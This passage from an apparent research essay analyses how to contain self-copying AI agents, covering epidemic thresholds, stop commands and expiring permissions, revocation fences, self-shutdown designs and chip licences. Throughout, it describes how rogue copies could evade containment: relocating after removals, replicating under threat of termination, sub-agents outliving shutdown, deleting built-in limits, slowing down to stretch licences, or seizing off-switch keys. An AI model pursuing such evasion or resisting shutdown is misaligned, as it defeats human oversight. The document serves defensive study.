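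An outbreak that is certain to die out can still infect many machines first, so Sellke and colleagues also calculated its likely size. Starting with ten infected machines and a limit of 10,000 addresses per machine, there was a 99% probability that fewer than 360 machines would become infected. The average was about 60, but individual outbreaks varied widely. With a limit of 5,000, there was a 95% probability that the total would be 27 or fewer. Ordinary users would hardly notice either limit. Of 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 97% contacted fewer than 100 addresses in thirty days, and the busiest contacted about 4,000.

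The method limits total attempts instead of their rate, so it also works on slow worms and would be useful against an AI agent that copies itself slowly. A cloud company could similarly limit how many new servers an account may start before a person reviews it, without having to decide whether the account belongs to an agent. But the guarantee applies only if every machine has the limit and someone reliably cleans the machines that reach it. An infected machine without a limit can keep searching indefinitely. Sellke and colleagues also assumed that the worm picks addresses at random, whereas an agent that chooses likely targets would find far more victims in the same number of attempts.

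When defenders can cover only part of a network, it matters which part they cover. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated infections on two kinds of network, both averaging six links per node. In the first, all nodes had similar numbers of links, and protecting about 38% of the nodes stopped the infection, whether they were chosen at random or by favouring the best-connected.

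The other network was scale-free, meaning that a few hubs had enormous numbers of links while most nodes had few. Hubs catch an infection easily and pass it to many others, and random protection misses most of them because they are rare. In a scale-free network of unlimited size, random protection eradicates the infection only if it covers every node. Real networks are finite and have a lower threshold, but it approaches 100% as the network grows. Protecting the best-connected nodes first stopped the infection once about 16% of nodes were protected.

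Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani repeated the test on a 6,313-node map of part of the real internet. Protecting a random quarter of the nodes reduced the infection by less than half, while protecting a very small share of nodes, chosen for having the most connections, eliminated it. Moore and colleagues similarly found that 100 well-connected providers contained worms better than over 5,000 randomly chosen customer networks did.

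For AI agents, the hubs would presumably be the large cloud companies and model providers. If most copies pass through a few of them, a small group of cooperating firms could do a lot to contain the agents. But nobody has mapped the network over which such agents would spread, so it is not known whether most copies would pass through so few firms.

### Models of spreading AI agents

Researchers have begun to build epidemic models for AI agents, mostly for cases where a malicious instruction spreads among agents that are already running. In these models, a cleaned agent can catch the instruction again, so the infection may settle at a steady level instead of dying out or reaching every agent.

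*AgentWorm* (2026) calculates that level from attack success rates measured on several models. It assumes that each infected agent has five chances per cycle to infect others. At success rates of 40% to 84%, depending on the model, each infected agent would cause 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per cycle. If operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, about 95% of all agents would end up infected even with the most resistant model. By the same formula, cleaning half of them per cycle would still leave 37% to 58% of agents infected, and ending the outbreak would require cleaning 67% to 81% per cycle. These are projections from single attacks, and nobody has observed such an outbreak.

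In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, R fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. The paper warns that an observer who saw only the falling R might credit a containment measure that had done nothing.

The baseline model also treats copies as independent, so a thousand copies are a thousand times as productive as one. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) instead model agents that cooperate to obtain access and computing power for new members. In each period, a share μ of the agents disappears and the group makes one attempt to expand. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), where N is the number of agents, and success adds κ new agents for each existing one. The population grows if κ × p(N) is greater than μ. Because larger groups succeed more often, there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, even if no individual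 agent becomes more capable.

In their example, expansion has to succeed 20% of the time to offset losses. A group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, so it declines. Each doubling of the group reduces its probability of failure by about 2.4%, which puts the critical size at about 463 agents. That figure is very sensitive to the assumed benefit of cooperation. Doubling the exponent that controls this benefit would lower the critical size to about 86.

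If cooperation does work like this, a single sweep could succeed without a permanent rise in the removal rate, because the population would start to decline once it fell below its critical size. Delay would do more harm if it let the population grow past that size. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and do not claim that any current population is close to a threshold. They also assume that the share of agents lost stays the same as the group grows and that computing power does not become scarce. Both assumptions make takeoff more likely in the model, since a large group is easier to notice and needs more hardware.

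### Where AI copies differ from worms

Few machines can run a copy that carries its own weights, whereas Code Red could run on any of 360,000 vulnerable web servers. Air and colleagues note that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. This scarcity lowers b from the start, and b falls further as copies occupy the available machines. The heavy load on those machines should also raise d. The coverage threshold for these copies may therefore be well below the figures for worms.

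Copies that rent their model are a closer match, because they could spread as widely as a worm. But they all depend on a model provider, so unlike Code Red, they have hubs.

Unlike worms, AI copies may also be able to adapt to removal, which would make them harder to contain. Code Red kept searching at random after defenders began filtering, but an agent might notice that copies at one company keep disappearing and place the next ones elsewhere. The cluster test by Liu and colleagues examined a related risk, that agents replicate when persistently threatened with termination. Removal may therefore change all three of b, c and m in the model.

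Nobody has measured these rates for AI agents spreading in the wild. Wu and colleagues say that R for agent systems has to come from experiments on instrumented clusters, which they have not yet run. Even a good estimate of coverage made before a takedown could quickly go out of date, because the copies had no reason to hide until then.

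## Stop commands and permissions that expire

Taking down copies one at a time requires finding each of them first. A system's makers can avoid this search by building the system to halt either when it receives a signal (a stop command) or when it stops receiving one (an expiring permission). The dead man's handle on a train works the second way, applying the brakes when the driver lets go.

A stop command works only if someone sends it, the network delivers it, the system confirms that the sender is authorized, and the system carries it out. If each of these four steps works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the command works about 96% of the time, and about 39 of 1,000 copies of the system keep running. Without the authorization check, anyone could halt the system, but the check can also block a legitimate command, for example if the operator has lost the key.

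If a system's permission to run expires unless renewed, a lost message or a cut cable halts the system. Someone who wants it to keep running can defeat a stop command by blocking it, but would have to forge a renewal to defeat an expiry. However, someone who wants to halt the system only has to block its renewals.

Expiry is also simpler to build than early withdrawal. In *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026), a design for computing across several organisations, anyone who checks a permission can see whether it has expired. Withdrawing it early requires a separate notice to everyone who might check it, and the prototype does not include these notices. Checkers may also rely on an outdated notice. *zk-X509* (2026), a system for proving identity with digital certificates, describes how someone whose certificate has been revoked can present an older revocation list that does not yet include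 it. The old list passes until it expires, typically after 24 hours, or 72 for some Korean issuers. A stop command sent through a periodic list is therefore no faster than an expiring permission.

### Tasks that outlive the agent

A command that halts an agent may not halt the work it has handed to others. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which someone shuts down a supervisor agent but the sub-agents it launched keep running unseen. They recommend passing the stop command down the chain of sub-agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, add that this requires a reliable record of every process an agent has started or delegated, and a safe way to resume if the stop was a mistake. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes linking agents' credentials so that revoking one invalidates all those derived from it.

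Revoking a whole chain can still stop too little or too much. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, imagine a program that works for two clients, A and B. A's task has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with a supplier. A's operator then successfully cancels the task and revokes its key, and the task's process exits. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the shared program can still complete the reservation. Deleting the program would prevent that but also end B's legitimate work.

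The proposed solution is a "fence" at each service where an action would take effect. The fence refuses any request that rests on the withdrawn authorisation, whoever makes it. A coordinator then collects a signed report from each service and accounts for every message between them, because two services can both truthfully report that nothing is pending while a message is in transit between them. If a report is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't make it count as a successful stop. In a test without real service providers, a previously scheduled action went through in all three runs that lacked fences, two of which relied on cancellation alone, but fences blocked it when they were in place. The method can't certify a service that offers neither a fence nor a way to check what it is doing, and this limitation probably applies to much of the internet.

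Ordinary agent software often fails to carry out a much simpler stop. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building harnesses. The tests involved no AI model, so any failure came from the framework itself. All six had at least one configuration in which an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In four, an action took effect after its time limit had passed. Five let a person approve an action in advance, and in all five, another action from the same step could go ahead while the framework waited for the person's answer.

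With real models, this last failure occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan had written the tasks to make it possible, and it did not occur on more natural tasks because the models made their changes one at a time. Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs. A job that regularly reported back received the cancellation and did nothing further, but without those reports the same job completed its action.

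Khan's repair resembles Zhu and Wang's. Every action must pass through a gate outside the framework. The gate adds about a millisecond and blocked all the failures Khan had measured. Like the fences, it works only if the agent cannot bypass it.

### How long a permission should last

Suppose a permission is valid for a period L. If the issuer decides to stop a system just after renewing its permission, the system keeps running for the whole of L. If an outage at the issuer lasts longer than L, every legitimate user's system halts. Shortening L lets the issuer stop a system sooner, but it also means that shorter outages halt legitimate users.

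In a made-up example, an agent acts every ten seconds and renews its permission almost continuously. The issuer has ten outages a year, averaging 30 minutes each, and the share lasting longer than L minutes is e^(−L/30).

| Validity period L | Actions after the decision to stop | Outages a year that halt everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 | 8.5 |
| 30 minutes | 180 | 3.7 |
| 1 hour | 360 | 1.4 |
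| 2 hours | 720 | 0.2 |
| 4 hours | 1,440 | 0.003 |

The last rows are probably too optimistic, because very long outages are likely more common than this formula assumes. The middle column shows why *AI Identity* (2026) calls ordinary expiry too coarse for agents, whose actions can spread through a chain of tools long before a permission runs out.

Renewing early does not remove the trade-off. If the agent renews every h minutes and each renewal resets the permission to L minutes, the time left is always between L − h and L. The agent will survive any outage shorter than L − h, but it will also run for at least L − h after a decision to stop. With a one-hour permission and a renewal every ten minutes, both figures are 50 minutes. They have to be equal because an agent that detects only a missing renewal cannot distinguish a refusal from an outage.

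With an explicit stop command, the issuer can halt most copies within seconds and let the rest stop when their permissions expire. In the earlier example, only 39 of 1,000 copies would keep running until their permissions expired, so L could be long enough to outlast most outages.

Another option is to treat actions differently according to how much harm they could do. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes a checkpoint for agents that manage computer infrastructure. The checkpoint refuses all high-consequence actions whenever it cannot get up-to-date information on revocations. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that checks a kill switch before every action, so a stop takes effect at the next action and L is practically zero. But the check delays every request, so it has to be very fast, and designers have to choose whether to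 halt all agents or let them all continue when the switch cannot be reached.

Messages also get lost without any outage. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), agents report at a regular interval, and a server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals of silence, which allows for one lost report. Suppose an agent reports every minute and 1% of reports go missing at random. A server that allowed for no lost reports would raise about 14 false alarms per agent per day. Allowing for one reduces this to about one a week, and allowing for two reduces it to about one every two years, but each extra report allowed for delays detection of a real failure by another minute. The protocol only reports an agent's status, but a system that halted agents when they went silent would have the same tradeoff between false alarms and delay.

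### The spacecraft timer

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so nobody on Earth can approve each action of a spacecraft there. Nobody can visit it to repair a broken link either. The encyclopedia article *Command-loss timer* explains that a communication fault could therefore permanently disable a spacecraft that had no way to respond by itself. A command-loss timer restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If it runs out, the spacecraft treats this as a sign of a reception fault and begins a prepared response, such as switching to a backup receiver.

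NASA's *Fault Protection* describes a general response called safing, in which a spacecraft ends its stored sequence of commands and powers down non-essential equipment, but keeps the radio link through which its operators can take over again. An AI agent whose permission had expired could similarly close its open tasks and accept instructions only from its operator. This would deal with some of the work that an abrupt halt leaves unfinished, but it relies on the agent to carry out these steps properly.

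A timer must also be independent of the system it is supposed to stop. NASA's *Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997) describes a mission that ended because thrusters kept firing past their shutdown time. The countdown timer was defective, and a software update had left out the patch for it. Engineers had planned a separate watchdog timer, but the project lacked the resources to build it.

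### Machines that lack their own instructions

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Ralph Merkle worked on how to control machines that, unlike spacecraft, could reproduce. These were molecular assemblers, hypothetical microscopic devices that could build objects, including more assemblers, out of individual molecules. Earlier designs gave each assembler a complete set of plans. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains the alternative, called the broadcast architecture, in which one large computer holds the plans and sends simple instructions to many small constructors, which follow them as they arrive. Merkle called these constructors "gutless wonders" because they could barely interpret an order to move an arm by one nanometre.

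Freitas and Merkle compare this design to a living cell, where the nucleus sends out instructions and up to ten million ribosomes build proteins from them. They call it "inherently safe" because a constructor can do nothing on its own. In effect, each permission lasts for one instruction. But their argument rests on a design that nobody has built. A constructor that followed any signal of the right form would also follow instructions from a stranger's transmitter, and the design does not prevent somebody else from building an assembler that carries its own plans.

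A copy of an AI agent that rents its model is much like a constructor, while a copy with its own weights is like the older assemblers.

The same book, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, lists a second route to safe replication, the "vitamin architecture", in which the machine needs a material that it cannot make. This dependence may not last. The book quotes its co-author Merkle, who expected that early assemblers would need almost all their compounds supplied, while later ones would make whatever was cheaper to produce internally. Agents have a similar incentive to switch from a rented model to one they can run themselves, since it may be cheaper and no provider can refuse them.

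In 2015, Rovner and colleagues at Yale built a version of the vitamin design by altering the bacterium *E. coli* so that three of its essential proteins required a synthetic amino acid. Among about 100 billion cells, none could grow without the amino acid, either after 7 days on solid medium or after 20 days in liquid. The US National Institutes of Health recommends that fewer than one cell per 100 million escape, so the result was at least a thousand times better than the guideline.

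It does not show that the escape rate is zero. A 1,000-litre tank with a billion cells per millilitre holds 10^15 cells, so a rate of 1 in 100 billion would produce 10,000 escapes.

Using three proteins helps because a cell that repairs one must still repair the other two. If repairs were independent and each had a one in a million chance, one cell in 10^18 would have all three. But a single mutation can sometimes let a cell bypass all three requirements, and the Yale group had to delete genes that made this possible. Similarly, three requirements on an AI agent would protect little better than one if the same stolen password satisfied them all.

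### Copies that lose the limit

Any limit that copies carry with them has the same weakness. If each of N copies has a probability p of losing the limit, the expected number that lose it is N × p. For a million copies and a probability of 1 in 10,000, that is 100. A stop will halt the other 999,900 copies and leave those 100 as the whole population. After about 13 doublings there will be a million copies again, and they will not respond to the next stop.

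Software copies itself far more accurately than bacteria do, so p may be tiny if random errors are the only cause. But a person or an agent can delete the limit on purpose and pass on the altered version. Escapes are then no longer independent, and the expected number is little use for predicting them, because there might be none for years and then thousands in a day.

The WannaCry worm is the best-known example of a limit built into each copy. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers, encrypting their files and demanding payment. Each copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody had registered, and shut down if it got an answer. The British security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the name and registered it for about ten dollars, without knowing what effect this would have. After that, new copies that could reach the domain shut down before doing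 any damage.

This was a stop command, so copies that received no answer carried on. A company whose firewall blocked the domain, perhaps because it looked malicious, remained at risk. Files that the worm had already encrypted stayed encrypted. Within days, researchers found versions with a different domain and at least one with the check removed, which took only a small change to the program. The domain saved many computers, but it worked so well partly because the worm's creators had included the check and other people had had little time to remove it.

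The limit therefore has to be in something a copy cannot take with it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) takes this principle from industrial emergency stops, where the ability to halt a process lies outside the process. Expiring permissions fit the principle if the bank, the model provider or another service checks them, because editing the copy does not change what the service accepts.

The permission must also be impossible to copy. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), agents today typically hold secrets that anyone who obtains them can use elsewhere. The paper proposes keeping the keys in hardware that does not release them, so a copy of the agent on another machine would need its own authorisation. Licences built into processors would apply the same control to computation. Without them, a copy with its own weights on a hijacked server would lose access to the bank when its permission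 lapsed, but it would keep running.

### A system that wants to be shut down

All of these designs require somebody to decide to stop the system. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores a system that would halt itself once it became too capable. Its developers would make being shut down its main goal and useful work its secondary goal. The system would do the work while it was too weak to shut itself down, because that was the best it could achieve, and would switch itself off once it was able to.

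An AI that wants to be shut down might pursue that goal destructively, or build other AI systems first to make sure that it stayed off. Conitzer therefore places the AI inside two nested sandboxes, environments that restrict what software can reach. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak enough for the AI to break out if it gains any ability that would worry the developers. A shutdown button lies just outside the inner sandbox. For example, the developers could set up a web page that shuts the AI down when anyone visits it, and tell the AI the address. If the AI ever gained unrestricted access to the web, or could talk a person into visiting the page, it could quickly get itself shut down.

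Conitzer describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each ability, and makes an assumption in four parts. For every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level such that:

- any AI at or above the lower level can break out of the inner sandbox;
- developers will test an AI between the two levels before they try anything stronger;
- that AI will immediately break out and press the button;
- the developers will then stop building stronger AI.

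It follows that nobody ever creates a dangerous AI. To reach the dangerous level, developers would first have to test the weaker AI, which would shut itself down, and they would go no further. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, and Conitzer says the proof is meant to show how hard a foolproof arrangement would be.

The second part looks doubtful because, in the Palisade test, the success rate rose fivefold between two Claude models released three months apart. Developers could test more versions during training, but they would have to know which abilities to look for. The third part is no safer. Conitzer notes that an AI trained to complete every objective it receives might postpone its shutdown until it had finished its other work, and make major changes to the world in the meantime. As for the fourth, a company whose AI keeps switching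 itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the AI does the job.

People might also come to depend on an AI that runs for years before finding a way out. Conitzer suggests that the ways out should be puzzles an AI solves either immediately or never. The AI might also waste effort looking for a way out, although Conitzer expects developers to be able to limit this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that technical solutions to the problem sometimes carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make the AI less useful.

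Conitzer proposes the method as a failsafe for developers to add to other precautions, and it is more plausible in that role than as protection against copies already spreading. A trained goal is stored in the weights, so it is another limit that copies inherit and can lose.

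## Withholding computing power

Every copy of an AI system needs processors, even one that has its own weights and so needs no model provider, or one that runs on a hijacked server and so needs no money. Outsiders can cut off access to processors through the cloud company that rents them out, at the data centre that houses them, or in the chips themselves. Cloud companies end rentals every day. Shutting down a data centre is technically easy once someone has identified the right one. Chips that run only with a valid licence are still mostly at the design stage.

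### Cloud companies that check their customers

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Suspending a cloud customer's account is rated "currently deployable" because cloud companies do it routinely. Monitoring through billing records gets the same rating, since these records already show how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network traffic the chips use.

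Knowing whose account to suspend is the hard part. Ansari cites classifiers that recognise AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. A rogue copy would probably be running a finished model, as many paying customers do, rather than training one, so even a perfect detector of training would miss it. According to Ansari, most hardware measures have the same gap because regulators have assumed that dangerous abilities arise mainly during training.

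Checking who customers are could help more. Banks have to establish who a customer is and who owns it, and similar "know your customer" rules could apply to anyone who rents many processors. An AI agent would then have to forge documents or find someone to stand in for it. Ansari considers such checks straightforward for a single cloud company. But a customer turned away by one company can try another, or spread its orders across several so that none looks large. Training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which in theory could have been split into 58 jobs of 10^22 each. Copies of an agent would be even easier to spread out, because they can work without exchanging any data.

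An agent could also take over an honest customer's account, which would pass a check on its owner. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on models that are already running, notes that identity checks for hardware apply to an account, while those for a hosted model can apply to each request.

The US government has begun to regulate rented computing power, though for a different reason. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies from China and certain other countries from renting abroad the chips they may not buy. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in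 The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre changes whom it serves. The department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A government can therefore try to control computing power beyond its borders, as long as foreign data centres want chips that depend on its technology. But this rule would do little against a rogue AI. At two H100s each, 375 copies of Qwen3.5-122B would fit under the limit, and the required checks cover where a customer's owners are based, not whether a person is in charge.

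*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests making cloud companies legally liable for the agents running on their hardware, which would give the companies a reason to monitor the agents more closely. It concedes that this achieves little if the AI can easily manipulate or bypass the monitoring.

### Shutting down a data centre

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list what governments would need to halt dangerous AI work, with an appendix on emergencies. They consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems that run only in data centres, but finding the right hardware is harder. Investigators might trace a system through its internet address, or recognise its activity from watermarks and other signs of AI-written text. In the optimistic case, this leads to a few data centres. If copies of the system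 are on home computers or a botnet, Barnett and colleagues think tracking them down could be "effectively impossible".

Electricity use gives investigators little help. BLOOM's training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady load of 150 kilowatts. Two H100s, at their rated 700 watts each, draw about as much as a portable heater. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre, but they can't identify one customer among hundreds in a declared one.

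Shutting down a whole data centre to stop a rogue copy also stops the other work running there. If the copy is using two of 10,000 chips, a full shutdown switches off 5,000 times as much computing as necessary. The operator could disconnect only the affected server, if it can identify the server and is willing to help. It would have to act quickly, because an agent that copies itself within an hour, as in the Palisade test, could move before anyone reached it. Cutting the power also doesn't erase the disks, so the weights and the harness could start again when the power came back unless somebody removed them first.

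Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of each requirement from low, where not even a working prototype exists, to high, where no technological hurdle remains. Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and inspecting data centres regularly both rate high, so governments could use existing technology to start listing where the chips are. Moving AI compute into a small number of registered data centres rates medium. Chips that report their own location, controls built into chips, restrictions on consumer machines, and models that can run only on particular hardware all rate low. The last of these would make stolen weights much less useful to a copy.

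They also assessed five plans for a halt, all of which need substantial control over compute. Most rely on at least some measures that rate low. One plan would stop the production of new AI chips, which rival states could verify from outside by watching the factories. That would limit how many more copies of an AI could run, but it would leave every existing chip running.

### Chips that need a licence

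The idea of a licence in the chip itself predates the current designs. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened "security module" on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from running unless it had up-to-date software and, where required, a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. CNAS mainly wanted to enforce export controls by making smuggled chips useless.

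A single module gives an attacker a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which checks for permission on its own. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer wires a public key into each block. The authoriser, for instance a regulator, keeps the matching private key somewhere else.
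2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser uses the private key to sign a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with its public key. If the licence is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Every operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the piece of circuitry that it controls.

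The public key can only check signatures, so an attacker who reads it off the chip can't use it to forge a licence. The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie chose an expiring permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

Each block controls something simple but essential, such as a switch that routes data left or right. If a few blocks stop, the chip's calculations go wrong, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

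Petrie designed this licensing scheme to stop people from using large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, without permission. It fits a self-copying AI less well, because the licence authorises a chip, not the program running on it. If a copy hijacks a company's server, it uses the company's valid licences. The authoriser can refuse to renew them, but only after somebody has identified the chips involved, and the refusal also stops the company's own work. Licences that permit only certain model weights or approved tasks would be much more useful for containing copies, but Petrie leaves them to future work.

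The allowance also limits computation rather than time, so a licence that covers three days at full speed would last a month at a tenth of the speed. A copy that expected to lose its licence could therefore run for longer by slowing down.

### What exists and what the law requires

Many of the components already exist. The H100 has keys fused into it during manufacture, will not start with unsigned firmware and can prove to a remote party what software it is running. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock with a licence. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could close the remaining gaps in 18 months to four years. But Nvidia said in December 2025 that nobody could remotely disable its AI processors, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*.

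| Part | Status in late 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending a cloud account | In routine use | Doesn't reach privately owned machines |
| Signed firmware and remote checks of a chip's software | On sale | Makers didn't design it to resist someone with physical access to the chip |
| Estimating a chip's location from signal delays | In early use | Shows where the chip is, not what it is doing |
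| Counting operations on the chip | Counters exist for debugging | Firmware can access them, so they are not secure |
| Thousands of off-switches in one chip | Proposal | Needs new chips |
| Licences that several governments have to sign | Proposal | Nobody has worked out how to manage the keys |

Location checks have advanced the most. A server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the response, but not closer. Using several servers can narrow down the location.

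Nvidia uses signal delays in software called Fleet Intelligence, which runs on more than 100,000 of its data-centre processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. In late 2026 the company began to require it outside the United States at "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. When Nvidia described the software in 2025, it could report on a chip but not control it.

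The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying that exported AI chips haven't been diverted to countries such as China. The department could choose inspections or inventories instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March 2026 text called for "periodic" inspections, which would give owners a chance to move chips beforehand, and gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

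The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had yet to pass. As Eastland describes it, the bill would help authorities find chips but wouldn't let them switch any off.

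Another Nvidia product, Sentry, which the press has called a kill switch, works quite differently from a chip licence. It runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor in the server, and inspects the traffic between agents, models and outside services. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports Nvidia's claim that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross its boundaries. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* explains that Sentry should keep working even if the agent escapes its software sandbox or someone compromises the main system.

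This gives Sentry the independence that an emergency stop needs, but the data-centre operator has to install it and write its rules. It can contain agents on the operator's own servers, but an outsider can't use it on a copy that has reached someone else's servers. Whether it recognises harmful behaviour also depends on how well the operator has written the rules.

### How much compute is within reach

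Barnett and colleagues give no figure for how the world's AI compute divides between large data centres, small clusters and home computers. The share of a population of copies that an outsider could reach also depends on how much hardware each copy needs, because a large model can run in far fewer places than a small one.

Qwen3.5-122B takes up roughly one byte for each of its 122 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, so the last two rows of the table use hypothetical models at the same ratio. The figures leave out the working memory a model also needs.

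| Model | 80-gigabyte chips per copy | Where it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | A single server, or a home computer with a high-end graphics card |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | A single server |
| 1 trillion parameters | 13 | Two eight-chip servers with a fast connection |
| 5 trillion parameters | 63 | Eight such servers |

Copies of the largest models would probably be confined to data centres and well-equipped clusters, whose owners are relatively easy to find. If those owners cooperated, coverage could plausibly come close to 100%. Coverage could be far lower for a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, which could also run on home computers. CNAS wanted its licences to apply mainly to data-centre chips, and Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt home computers from monitoring unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little compute.

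Even high coverage leaves room for many copies. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the world has the equivalent of 10 million H100s and that 95% of them are in data centres whose operators cooperate. That exceeds the 83% threshold in the earlier example, so the population would shrink if copies landed on chips at random. But the remaining 500,000 chips could hold 250,000 copies of Qwen3.5-122B, and an agent that looked for those chips could make the effective coverage much lower. Each copy can also serve several agents at once, so there could be more than 250,000 agents.

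The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability is also falling. Ansari describes how developers use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, and cites evidence that models well below regulatory thresholds can already pose significant risks. Lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt much ordinary academic and commercial work. A population that can only run in data centres today may therefore have a successor that can run almost anywhere.

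Chips already sold are a further problem for chip licensing. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip in the world required a licence from some date, the share of computing power without a licence check would be 2^(−t/10) after t months. It would fall to half after ten months, a quarter after twenty and about 4% after four years. Licensed chips would reach the 83% threshold after about 26 months, or roughly four to six years including the 18 months to four years that CNAS allowed for development.

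Old chips can keep working even as their share of the world's computing power falls. A million of them would have room for 500,000 copies of Qwen3.5-122B whether they made up half of that power or 4% of it.

### Tampering, abuse and outages

Anyone who owns a chip can try to disable its off-switch. Petrie argues that physical tampering would require thousands of precise edits per chip, on circuits with features too small for most editing tools. Ansari is less confident about the small blocks, because 40,000 transistors may not leave enough room for protection against attackers who disturb the chip's voltage or measure its power use. Some states could probably defeat the switches in a few chips, but Ansari thinks it implausible that they would do so in thousands. On this view, tampering must cost companies and criminals more than complying, and tampering by states must leave traces that inspectors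 can find.

An AI agent on a distant server can't cut into a chip without human help. It would have to look for errors in the chip's software and licence checks, or for the private keys.

Someone could also sabotage the chips before they leave the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique protects well enough against this, and recommends combining several. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips. If 1% of all the chips had been altered, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time, although the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration.

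The private keys are an even more attractive target. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes backups in several places, special hardware for storing keys and different keys for different batches of chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, raises the possibility that a misaligned AI could seize an off-switch and use it to shut down other AI systems. Any AI systems that defenders relied on would then stop while the hostile one kept running.

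Whoever legitimately holds the keys could abuse them too. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist giving a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, the power to switch off their computers. Calls in the United States for location checks led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about possible back doors. The usual reply is to divide the keys among several governments, but the more signatures a licence needs, the fewer governments it takes to block a renewal. Suppose five governments hold keys. If a licence needs any three signatures, a thief has to steal three keys, and it takes three governments to block a renewal. If it needs all five, a thief has to steal five keys, but any one government can halt every chip by refusing to sign.

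Petrie would make licences last for days, and in an emergency deliver them by satellite or hand-carried storage device, so that network failures don't halt legitimate users. Withholding a licence could therefore take days to stop a chip. At the pace of the Palisade test, an agent would have time for at least 72 rounds of copying in three days. Chip licences could limit how long a population of copies survives, but stopping its initial spread would require something faster.

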